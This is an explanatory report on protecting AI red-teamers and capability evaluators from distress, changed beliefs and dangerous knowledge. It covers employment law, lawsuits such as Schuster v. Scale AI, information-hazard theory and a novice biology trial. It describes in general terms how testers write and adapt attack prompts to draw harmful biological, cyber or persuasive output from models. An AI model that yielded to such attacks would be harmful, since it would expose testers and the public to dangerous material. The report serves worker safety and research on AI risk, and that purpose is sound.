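# Protecting the staff who test hazardous AI capabilities before the risks are known

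## The work, the people who do it and what their employers owe them

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an opponent would. The US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy, and computer-security teams later adopted it for staged break-ins. An AI red-teamer tries to make a system produce harmful output or behaviour so that its developer can measure the problem and fix it. Capability evaluators measure how far a model can get with a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. The same person may well do both jobs.

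Red-teamers elicit the most harmful behaviour a model is capable of, often before anyone knows how harmful it is, and some say the work has made them ill. There is little direct evidence about them. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write that "we know far too little about this work", and their paper is an essay, not an empirical study. Most reasoning about red-teamers' safety therefore draws on older occupations, chiefly content moderation (reviewing social media posts) and the handling of untested chemicals and radiation.

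### The working day

Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, interviewed experts and took part in real exercises before publishing *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). The report describes a process in which a firm assembles a team and sets its objectives, the team writes attack prompts and enters them into the model, someone analyses which attacks produced harmful output, and the firm acts on the findings. The tester's job is the middle of this process, which involves writing a prompt, reading and judging the answer, then rewording the prompt and trying again. Software can take over some of the writing and judging.

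Red-teamers adapt their prompts as they go, whereas a benchmark test puts the same fixed questions to every model. Ofcom notes that if early prompts reveal a weakness, testers can probe it further. This is good testing practice, but it also means that testers tend to be exposed to more harmful material where the model is worst.

Testers handle material in four areas. The most familiar is disturbing content. Gillespie and colleagues list graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and child abuse, which are nearly the same categories as in social-media moderation. Unlike moderators, red-teamers often have to write the provocation as well as read the reply.

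In biology and chemistry testing, an evaluator asks the model to explain or troubleshoot a procedure that could contribute to a weapon, then judges whether the answer would work. The grader must already know the right answer or be willing to learn it. In cyber-attack testing, the evaluator typically gives the model tools and a practice network, then reads the logs of its actions, which may include working attack code. Persuasion testing differs because the tester may hold long conversations with a system that is trying to change someone's mind, possibly the tester's own.

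### Employees, contractors and the rest

A large AI company may have a dedicated red team on its payroll. These employees have job security, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and that non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies also use testers who are not employees. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Companies often offer such people reputation, free model access or job prospects instead of money. Anthropic, early in its model development, enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers (people who pick up small paid tasks online) and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Companies are also shifting the work to outside vendors, often overseas. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest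 models in an event open to novices and even children. Governments also test models, and Ofcom cites the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, as an example.

Nobody has published a count of red-teamers by employment status. The closest information available is about data workers, the much larger group who label, rate and write material for AI training, some of whom also do red-teaming. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that the privacy group noyb, in its complaints, put the number of freelancers on one platform, Outlier, at more than 900,000, and that Outlier's owner, Scale AI, called the complaints' claims unfounded. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes most data workers as independent contractors. Clarkson is suing on their behalf, so it has an interest in describing them that way,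 but the platforms themselves call their workers contributors, not employees.

The label determines who pays for health insurance, who can claim compensation for a work injury, and whether safety law applies at all. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives an idea of conditions at the bottom of this market in the United States, based on a survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

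These figures come from a union and its ally, and from a small group of respondents who were not selected as red-teamers, so they support only a comparison. The pay structure still affects safety directly, because a right to skip a distressing task protects workers less if they earn nothing until the next task arrives.

### What a risk assessment needs, and what a new model leaves out

Occupational safety distinguishes between hazard, exposure, dose and risk, which people often confuse in everyday speech. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, even if nobody comes into contact with it, such as a sealed drum of solvent or an unopened folder of violent images. Exposure is contact between a person and a hazard, described by its kind, intensity and duration. Dose is the amount of exposure a person accumulates, in a stated unit. Risk is the probability and severity of harm at a given exposure.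 A mild hazard that someone is exposed to for a thousand hours can therefore pose a greater risk than a frightening one that nobody goes near.

The standard procedure for getting from the hazard to the risk dates from a 1983 report of the US National Research Council, and it has four steps:

1. Identify the hazard: establish that the agent can cause a particular harm.
2. Relate dose to response: find how the probability of harm changes as the dose rises.
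3. Measure exposure: find out how much contact people have.
4. Characterise the risk: combine the second and third steps into an estimate of who will suffer what.

If f(d) is the probability that a person with dose d is harmed, the expected number of people harmed in a group is f(d₁) + f(d₂) + …, with one term for each person. Calculating this number requires knowing f and each person's dose.

For a new AI model, there is no estimate of f, the function relating exposure to harm. No one has measured how the chance of harm rises with hours of red-teaming, or settled whether to measure exposure in hours, items or some weighting by severity. The list of hazards is also incomplete. Distress from violent material is an obvious candidate, given the experience of moderators, but a harm peculiar to a new system may not be on anybody's list. A red team could measure exposure better than most factories,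 because test software can log each prompt and answer with a time stamp. But the logs only accumulate during exposure, and they record what was on the screen, not what the tester took in. Without the second step, measuring f, the fourth step cannot be done. Specialists would call this an uncharacterised risk, one for which the relation between exposure and harm has not been measured.

People can take precautions before anyone has measured the risk. Safety engineers rank precautions in an order of preference called the hierarchy of controls: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protection. With a toxic solvent, an employer would first try to do without it, then switch to a milder one, then fit an extraction hood, then shorten shifts, and hand out masks only as a last resort. Engineers prefer the higher-ranked measures because they depend less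 on tired people doing the right thing every time.

Red-teaming fits this order awkwardly because the test is meant to produce harmful output, and a firm can't eliminate that output without giving up the test. The law already forces that choice for one category, child sexual abuse material. Ofcom observes that UK firms cannot directly red-team for it without making themselves liable to prosecution. For other categories, the realistic choices start lower in that order, with harmless stand-ins for the real material or software that blurs an image before a person sees it.

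### Six testers, four weeks, one unknown model

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives six testers access to an unreleased model for four weeks. Nobody knows whether it can write more vividly disturbing content than any earlier model, give real help with a pathogen, break into computer systems, or persuade people to change their minds. Two of the testers are employees of the developer, two are independent contractors hired through a vendor, one is a university biologist on a short consultancy, and one works for a government institute. On the first morning, the person running the exercise has to decide who sees what, and for how long.

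Even if all six testers finish in good health, their employer will still know little about how risky the work was. If each tester had a 39% chance of harm, all six would still finish unharmed about one time in twenty (0.61 to the sixth power is roughly 0.05). By the usual statistical convention, a clean record for six people therefore rules out only risks above about 39%, and any employer would find a far smaller risk intolerable.

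### The employer's duty when nobody has measured the hazard

Suppose one of the two contractors finishes the four weeks with severe, lasting anxiety, caused by an effect of prolonged conversation with the model that no one had studied. What the developer or the vendor owed this contractor depends heavily on where the contractor was working.

In the United States, the relevant rule is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers hazards that no specific standard addresses. An employer must provide "each of his employees" with a workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". The contractor's situation does not fit any of these three phrases. They are not an employee unless they can show that the developer or vendor controlled the work closely enough to make them one. A hazard counts as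 recognised only if the employer or its industry knew of it, and here neither did. Anxiety is also hard to fit under physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, does not even require an employer to log a mental illness as work-related unless the employee volunteers a professional's opinion that it is.

A hazard can become recognized over time, though. After Ofcom's paper and years of lawsuits by moderators, an AI company would struggle to claim that it had never heard of distress from violent content. A persuasion effect, or any other hazard specific to the new model, has no such history. In July 2025 OSHA also proposed to exclude from the clause hazards that are inseparable from inherently risky professional activities, such as sport and live entertainment. A developer could try to argue that red-teaming is one of these activities. That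 argument seems weak for most exposures, since the developer can test a model for violent images without leaving the same person in front of them all day.

European Union law imposes a broader duty. Under Framework Directive 89/391, an employer must ensure the safety and health of workers "in every aspect related to the work". The employer must avoid risks where possible, evaluate those it cannot avoid, and prefer collective protection to individual protection. The duty is not limited to recognised hazards or physical harm, and an employer that skipped the assessment because the model was new would be in breach. Member states may, however, relieve employers of responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, and an effect no one could have predicted might qualify. The larger gap is again employment status, because the directive defines a worker as a person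 employed by an employer, which excludes self-employed contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 should narrow that gap. Under it, people whom a digital platform directs and controls are presumed to be employed unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law.

Of the three legal systems, Britain's probably treats contractors best. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges an employer to protect its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a separate section imposes a similar duty towards non-employees whom its business may affect. The Act's definition of personal injury includes impairment of a person's mental condition. The test for what is "reasonably practicable" goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), under which an employer is excused only if the money, time and trouble needed to avert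 a risk are grossly disproportionate to it. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

If a hazard has not been measured, a court has no measure of the risk to weigh against the cost of precautions, which could help either side. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about knitting workers with hearing loss, a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that ordinary employers had not been in breach while they followed the official noise guidance of the day, although that guidance proved too lax to protect some workers. An AI developer could argue that it, too, had followed the best practice of its time. But a warning, a right to stop and a weekly check cost so little that even a small and doubtful risk would justify them. The contractor's case therefore looks stronger if the developer omitted cheap precautions than if it omitted expensive ones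 nobody had thought of.

ISO 45003, published in 2021, is an international standard on psychosocial risk, meaning the risk of harm from how work is organised, relations at work and inherently distressing tasks. It lists exposure to potentially traumatic events as a hazard, and it belongs to a family of standards in which "worker" covers anyone who works under the organisation's control, including contractors. Its wording fits the injured tester better than any of the statutes, but it is voluntary guidance. The tester could point to it as a sign of what a careful employer does, but could not sue under it.

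All of these rules also apply only within their own jurisdictions. If the vendor's contractor did the work from Nairobi or Manila, Kenyan or Philippine law would normally govern the workplace, wherever the model came from.

### *Schuster v. Scale AI*

One American lawsuit comes close to testing these questions for people whose work was very like red-teaming. On 17 January 2025, six workers filed a proposed class action against Scale AI, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They had trained AI models as independent contractors, known as "taskers", and they say the firms never accurately disclosed how disturbing the material would be (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*).

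The tasks they describe go well beyond labelling. According to a summary of the complaint, *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, the firm told one plaintiff, from Texas, to find an image for the category "Sex Related Crimes". She found a picture of a woman with her arms tied and had to write prompts asking the model how to hurt her. Others answered questions about suicide, bombs and murder. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, adds that some plaintiffs say they had to hold hours-long traumatic conversations in which the AI asked follow-up questions. They report nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. They also claim moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong, and "institutional betrayal", which is the harm done when an employer fails to prevent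 or respond to it.

They are suing for negligence and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* reports that they also accuse Scale of violating federal worker-safety law. Individuals cannot sue under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, but the Unfair Competition Law lets them sue over a business practice that is unlawful under another statute, which is probably why the plaintiffs cite the federal Act.

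Scale disputes the suit. Its spokesperson told Inc. that some safety projects involve sensitive content but that the company does not take on projects that may include child sexual abuse material. According to AFP, the company said it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. The plaintiffs say they received no warning and that the firms ignored people who asked for the promised therapy. The two accounts cannot both be true of the same projects, and the platform's records should resolve much of the disagreement.

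So far no court is known to have done so. Epstein Becker Green, in an undated commentary, treats the case as pending, and no published account reports a ruling on the merits or a settlement. The case is easy to confuse with *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a wage case in the San Francisco state court in which workers argued that Scale had misclassified them as contractors. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* explains that California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent trade. Scale agreed to settle for $12.5 million without admitting liability, and the court has given preliminary approval, so the court has not decided whether taskers are employees. Federal regulators are not about to decide it either, since the Department of Labor dropped its own wage investigation of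 Scale in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Morse's *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (2026) describes a new claim on behalf of thousands of students and others against a company that recruits AI trainers.

Winning employee status would have disadvantages as well as benefits for a worker with a psychological injury. Californian employees generally cannot sue an insured employer for negligence and must claim workers' compensation instead. For a psychiatric injury, that scheme normally requires six months' employment, so a new employee hurt during a four-week test would get nothing from it unless a sudden and extraordinary event caused the injury. A contractor doing the same work can at least bring a negligence claim, as the *Schuster* plaintiffs have.

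Testers who come through a vendor face a further obstacle to suing the developer, because in California whoever hires a contractor is generally not liable for injuries to the contractor's workers. In *Young v. ByteDance*, a judge let TikTok's moderators proceed with their claim despite that rule. *Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators’ Lawsuit*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that this was partly because TikTok had allegedly set unreasonable productivity standards and supplied unsafe equipment, namely faulty software for sorting the review queues. Similar suits by other moderators had failed, and Goldman was unsure why this one did not. The judge did not find that TikTok had harmed anyone, but by the same reasoning, a developer that gave the vendor's two contractors a defective content filter might have to answer for it in court.

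## How informational hazards differ from physical ones

A defective content filter, like a broken extraction hood, exposes the person working behind it to something harmful. Safety engineers developed their methods for solvents, noise, germs and radiation. An AI company can use many of these methods to protect its red-teamers, such as measuring exposure, capping it and moving staff to other work when they reach the cap. How well the methods work depends on how the information causes harm. They work worst for the technical knowledge that biology and cyber-attack testing can produce.

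### What counts as an informational hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk created when people spread, or might spread, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes, such as specific data (the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen) or a general idea (using nuclear fission to make a bomb). Drawing attention to something already public can also be hazardous, because it leaves an attacker fewer possibilities to search. A vivid description can trigger mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not, which Bostrom calls an evocation hazard.

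Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects, several of which could affect a tester. A psychological reaction hazard makes the recipient sad or otherwise worse off. A mindset hazard changes someone's whole outlook, as when knowing too much about the dark side of human affairs makes them cynical. A biasing hazard leads an already biased person further from the truth, and Bostrom remarks that gullible people often have reason to avoid highly persuasive ones.

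The effect least familiar from office work is the knowing-too-much hazard, in which having some information makes a person "a potential target or object of dislike". Bostrom's example is the death of Stalin's wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, in 1932. She had apparently killed herself, but the authorities blamed appendicitis, and the people who had found her body were in grave danger. In an allegedly unrelated trial, a court later condemned to death two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate. A red-teamer who knows an unpublished way around a model's safeguards could likewise become a target for criminals or a foreign intelligence service, even without intending to use it.

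Bostrom leaves out false information because he thinks many of the ways it does harm are obvious. This excludes much of what red-teamers see on screen. A generated image of a murder doesn't show a real event, and a model's persuasive argument may be entirely false.

One of his own cases partly closes the gap. Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and intends to obey it, but he does not know that it tells him to drink sea water. Bob would be harmed by learning something true, namely that the scripture contains this bad command. Similarly, a tester who trusted a model completely could be harmed by learning, correctly, that the model recommended stopping a medicine. But this reasoning applies only to someone who already defers to the source. It doesn't cover a tester who is sickened by a fabricated image, or one who is slowly persuaded by a model to believe something false.

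"Informational hazard" is a wider term than Bostrom's "information hazard" because it also covers false information. It includes anything that can cause harm through what a person sees, reads, learns or comes to believe, such as fabricated images, false arguments and working protocols. It also refers to the thing that can cause harm, whereas Bostrom's term refers to the risk.

### Three routes to harm

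A model's output can harm a tester by distressing them, even if the output is false and the tester does not believe it.

An informational hazard can change what the tester believes or does through argument, flattery or long familiarity. This harm is hard to detect because it can impair the judgment of the person who would report it. Testers who have acquired a false belief think they have learned something, so they have no reason to report it as they would a headache from solvent fumes.

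Finally, the tester may gain dangerous knowledge. This can put the tester at risk from people who want or fear that knowledge, and it can put others at risk if the tester misuses it, sells it or mentions it carelessly. Whether the knowledge is correct usually does matter here, because a protocol that fails won't help anyone cause harm. Even so, the tester could become a target if others thought the protocol worked.

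One tester can encounter all of these in a single exercise. In the hypothetical four-week test, suppose the model describes to the university biologist, in detail, how an epidemic would kill the people of her own city. Over the following days it convinces her that the developer is hiding something and gives her a laboratory step she had not known. A counsellor might help with the nightmares but not with her knowledge of the laboratory step, and she would probably not ask for help with the suspicion.

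### Testing the comparison with physical hazards

The case for treating these hazards like physical ones rests on four premises:

1. Harm rises with exposure.
2. An employer can measure exposure.
3. Removing the person ends the exposure.
4. The exposed person is the one harmed.

If all four are true, an employer can set an exposure limit, track each worker's exposure and send people home when they reach the limit, and this will protect everyone at risk. A hospital radiographer is a good example. Her badge records the radiation she receives, her exposure stops when she leaves the room, and any resulting cancer would be her own.

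Many physical hazards don't fit these premises. Radioactive dust in the lungs goes on irradiating a worker after the shift, so radiation specialists count, at the time of intake, the dose it will deliver over the next fifty years. Infections can harm people who were never in the building. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites incidents in 2003 and 2004 at three laboratories holding the SARS virus, which led to six infections that could have started further epidemics. Laboratories still work with such agents, but they rely on containment as well as limits on each person's hours. When a premise fails, the hazard may still be controllable, but the employer needs a different safeguard.

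The table applies each premise to each route. Nobody appears to have tested the premises on red-teamers, so the entries are judgements. The distress entries rely on the comparison with content moderators, and the others mostly follow from how beliefs and knowledge work.

| Premise | Distress | Changed beliefs or acts | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises with exposure | Plausible, though one item may be enough | Uncertain; one long conversation may matter more than many short ones | Fails: rereading adds little, and one missing step can outweigh a thousand pages |
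| An employer can measure exposure | Partly: logs show what appeared, not what the tester took in | Partly: logs show hours of conversation, not changes of mind | Partly: logs show access, not understanding |
| Removing the person ends the exposure | Partly: viewing stops, memories may not | Fails: the belief leaves with the tester, though it may fade | Fails: the knowledge leaves with the tester |
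| The exposed person is the one harmed | Mostly holds | Often fails: the tester's acts can harm others | Often fails: the victims may be strangers |

Distress is the informational hazard most like a physical one, and time limits make the most sense for it. Dangerous knowledge is the least like one, because it doesn't add up the way a physical dose does. Two hours of exposure at a given intensity deliver twice the dose of one hour, but reading the same document twice adds no danger because the reader learns no new facts. If two documents each contain half of a procedure, however, the danger of knowing both can be far greater than the sum of the dangers of knowing each alone. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about pieces of a puzzle in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, saying that a piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, and that the hardest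 pieces to discover are the most hazardous. For an employer, the combination of answers a tester sees may matter more than the number of hours that tester spends on biology.

### Why information is hard to contain

A thief can copy a file perfectly and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen vial would be missing from the freezer. A firm can therefore lose control of a dangerous answer without noticing, and recovering one copy gives no assurance about the others. Speech makes this worse, because a person can memorize the important part of a procedure inside a guarded building and repeat it to someone outside.

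Information also doesn't decay as many physical hazards do. Half of any amount of radioactive iodine-131 decays in about eight days, whereas a stored protocol will be just as legible in ten years. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can even become more hazardous when a technique it depends on becomes cheaper.

After a chemical spill, a worker can wash, and some poisons have an antidote. But nobody can deliberately make a tester forget a protocol, although memory fades and most testers would struggle to recite a long one a year later. Bostrom quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, saying that physicists had known sin and that "this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". Oppenheimer meant guilt, but the remark applies equally well to technical knowledge.

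How dangerous information is also depends on who reads it. Chlorine gas injures anyone who breathes it, but a protocol is useful only to people with enough skill, money, time and equipment. Lewis and colleagues observe that the same information could be hazardous if a rogue state had it and harmless if a would-be bioterrorist did. Much of the missing skill may be tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down.

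Informational hazards are also harder to warn about, because a useful warning about a dangerous technique has to convey something of the technique, whereas a skull and crossbones on a drum contains none of the poison. When scientists assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch and published their methods, journalists spelled out the implications. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, treats that coverage as an efficient way of spreading the hazard. Lewis and colleagues add that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme. A manager briefing testers has a smaller version of this problem. It is safe to write "This model may give real help with a pathogen" on a consent form, but the tester would learn little from it, and a more informative sentence could itself be a hazard.

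Withholding too much information also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues report that other laboratories eventually received the strains and contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had helped to delay an accurate assessment of the risk, which was smaller than it had seemed.

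### The same pathogen as a vial and as a protocol

A laboratory technician who drops a frozen vial of a dangerous virus can catch the disease without knowing what was in the vial. A written protocol for making the same virus can't infect the testers on a developer's red team who handle it.

Physical hazards are also easier to regulate than informational ones. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that acquiring a dangerous agent could be a criminal offence even when the purpose is to improve biosecurity. Police can check whether someone possesses a physical object, and a laboratory can count its stock. Even gross failures can be traced. In 2015 the United States discovered that it had sent out live anthrax instead of inactivated anthrax in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade. Nobody could produce a comparable figure for a protocol that had leaked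 for ten years. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls to research on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible, but critics have called such controls inappropriate for biological science.

Controls change when the hazard is data rather than a stored pathogen, as a recent proposal shows. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data might help an AI model learn dangerous capabilities. Most data would fall into level 0, with no restrictions. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the paper says there is "no other relationship" between the two systems. Suggested controls for the higher levels include hardware keys, tamper-proof access logs, download limits, and secure environments where researchers send their code to the data and only checked results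 come out.

A biosafety cabinet both keeps the sample in the room and protects the technician from it. The data controls are meant to protect the public from the user, and they do nothing for the user's own health. A developer that copied them for its red team would be monitoring its testers closely as possible sources of a leak, and might easily mistake that monitoring for looking after them.

### The tester who does not understand what they have read

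Suppose one of the vendor's contractors, who has never studied biology, comes across a working protocol while testing the model for violent content. She has been exposed to hazardous information, even though it bores her, changes none of her opinions, and describes something she couldn't carry out.

A tester who doesn't recognise the value of hazardous information can still pass it on. She may paste it into an ordinary bug report that two hundred people can open. She could also become a target, because outsiders who learn what she worked on can't tell that she didn't understand it.

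A tester who doesn't understand a hazardous output at first could come to understand it later, and she can ask the model to explain it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Although novices with models did about as well as those without on a long-form virology test, an employer shouldn't rely on a tester staying ignorant.

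*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) holds that the significance of a biological AI system depends partly on its user's expertise and on whether anyone can physically carry out its outputs. It offers risk tiers as a heuristic, not a validated score. On that reasoning, a protocol is more dangerous if the university biologist knows it than if the contractor does. The developer hired the biologist because she can tell a working protocol from nonsense, and the same ability makes her a more serious risk if she is careless, disloyal or under threat.

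### Novices following AI advice in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that involved both physical and informational hazards. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned participants to two groups: 76 had access to the internet without AI, and 77 also had access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters meant to catch dangerous requests and answers) switched off.

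The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered success, to 2.62.

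This is weak evidence that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Still, the contrast with the large gains on computer-based tasks fits the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

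To keep participants physically safe, the team gave everyone biosafety training and excluded anyone who could not complete it or refused to follow the rules. It also replaced dangerous materials with safer ones, a measure known as substitution in the hierarchy of controls. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens, and neither the bacteria nor the virus that participants worked with causes disease. Substitution also protected participants from the models' bad advice. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, but a participant who used them was more likely to spoil an experiment than to get infected.

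The team took different precautions against informational hazards. It made the tasks biologically unconnected, so that the product of one did not lead to a dangerous result in the next, and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. An ethics board approved the protocol, and participants could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent, which is better terms than many data workers get.

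The participants kept their new skills after the trial ended, even though they left the cells behind. That hardly matters for cell culture, which universities teach routinely, but it would matter if they had learned a rarer skill from a model.

The trial also roughly tests whether knowledge rises with exposure. Participants in the AI group used anywhere from almost no tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to 1.4 million, yet heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues say this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship", but the evidence is not very strong. The data are compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage to a large advantage for heavy users, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help. The participants were also novices learning a craft, so the result may not apply to red-teamers.

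### Is "exposure" only a metaphor?

A sceptic could object that "exposure" and "dose" are terms from toxicology, and that using them for informational hazards makes guesswork sound like measurement. A solvent enters the blood whatever the worker thinks of it, but a sentence affects only people who understand it, and affects each of them differently. There is also no unit for adding an hour of violent images to an hour of manipulative conversation.

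Exposure means contact with a hazard, and the hazard doesn't have to be a molecule. Bostrom compares taking in information through the senses with injecting, swallowing or inhaling a drug. He also gives an example on the border between informational and physical hazards. In 1997, a strobe-like explosion in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital, though mass hysteria may account for some viewers' symptoms. The word "exposure" still applies when people react differently to the same hazard. Doctors speak of exposure to peanuts, even though a trace can kill one person and have no effect on another.

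The objection about units is harder to answer. For distress, the vocabulary is at least testable, because an employer can roughly count the hours testers spend viewing violent images and see whether those with more hours fare worse. For changed beliefs, hours of conversation may be the wrong thing to count. For dangerous knowledge, the sceptic is largely right, because a weekly limit on reading a working protocol does not protect a tester who has already read it. An employer would do better to limit how many people read it and how many copies exist.

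## Distress and guilt from producing and reading harmful output

Psychologists have long studied how other people's suffering affects police officers, social workers and emergency crews, and have recently begun to study content moderators. The direct evidence on red-teamers consists mainly of one small survey, some interviews, and a few well-being ratings that Anthropic collected in 2022.

### Secondary trauma, moral injury and burnout

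Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms from contact with other people's suffering or depictions of it. A moderator with secondary trauma might see a video again in her mind while cooking, or become jumpy in crowds. The symptoms resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) notes that researchers use several overlapping names for such conditions. One of them, vicarious trauma, also covers a change in how people see themselves and the world.

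Moral injury, which the *Schuster* plaintiffs claim to have suffered, doesn't require fear or shock. A tester may be calm while getting a model to write effective racist propaganda, and only later feel ashamed of being good at it. Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness after long, heavy demands, and it can happen in jobs that involve no disturbing material, such as accounting.

The simplest way for an employer to tell secondary trauma, moral injury and burnout apart is to ask what troubles the tester. In secondary trauma it is what they saw, in moral injury what they did or allowed, and in burnout how much work they had. The answer affects what will help, because a month's leave may relieve exhaustion but not guilt. Asking only about sleep won't distinguish the three conditions, since all of them can disrupt it.

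DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, lists PTSD as a diagnosis but none of the three. A PTSD diagnosis therefore gives an injured worker stronger evidence to show an insurer or a court.

### Whether a screen can cause PTSD

DSM-5 requires a qualifying traumatic event for a PTSD diagnosis, and viewing material on a screen at work can count as one. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains that one way to qualify is "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events. The manual gives the example of police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. Exposure through pictures, films or electronic media counts only if it is work-related, so a moderator who watches killings as part of the job can qualify on this basis.

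A PTSD diagnosis requires both qualifying exposure and symptoms, such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness, that last more than a month. Most people who go through a potentially traumatic event never develop PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues cite research that about 4% do, and add that learning of a danger by watching others is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than facing it directly. But a moderator may review hundreds or thousands of items in a day.

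Some moderators become ill. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of PTSD in a moderator. A Spanish court has ruled that a moderator's mental illness was work-related.

A red-teamer's position is less clear, because the manual's wording implies that a traumatic event happened to somebody. On a strict reading, a tester who saw only fabricated images could have every symptom and still not qualify for the diagnosis, although a clinician could diagnose something else, such as an adjustment disorder. Testers who study real material to prepare their attacks would have a stronger case for the diagnosis. Gillespie and colleagues mention red-teamers who research harmful groups to learn how they behave, or immerse themselves in child-safety cases before testing whether a model would help an abuser.

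### The argument that playing the attacker is worse than watching

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming, which they call "interactional labor", has a hazard that moderation lacks. The tester plays a malicious user, anticipates what harm the model could do, gets the model to do it, documents it, and then starts again. The tester therefore helps to create the harmful material, while a moderator judges what a stranger has already posted.

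Pendse and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that taking part in harm damages people in ways that witnessing it doesn't. They cite several studies of American veterans in which those who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and exposure to violence. Without the adjustment for exposure, the difference might only have shown that the veterans who killed had also seen the worst fighting. Pendse and colleagues also cite studies of slaughterhouse workers, who have PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety, and they link these problems to the workers' part in the killing.

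Pendse and colleagues expect participation to matter because people draw conclusions about themselves from what they do, and someone who acts against their own values may conclude that they are a bad person. They base this partly on the psychologist Brett Litz's work on moral injury and partly on E. Tory Higgins's theory that people feel distress when they fall short of who they want or think they ought to be. One red-teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." If Pendse and colleagues are right, succeeding at the job could itself be harmful, because testers may take their success as a sign that they have a gift for cruelty.

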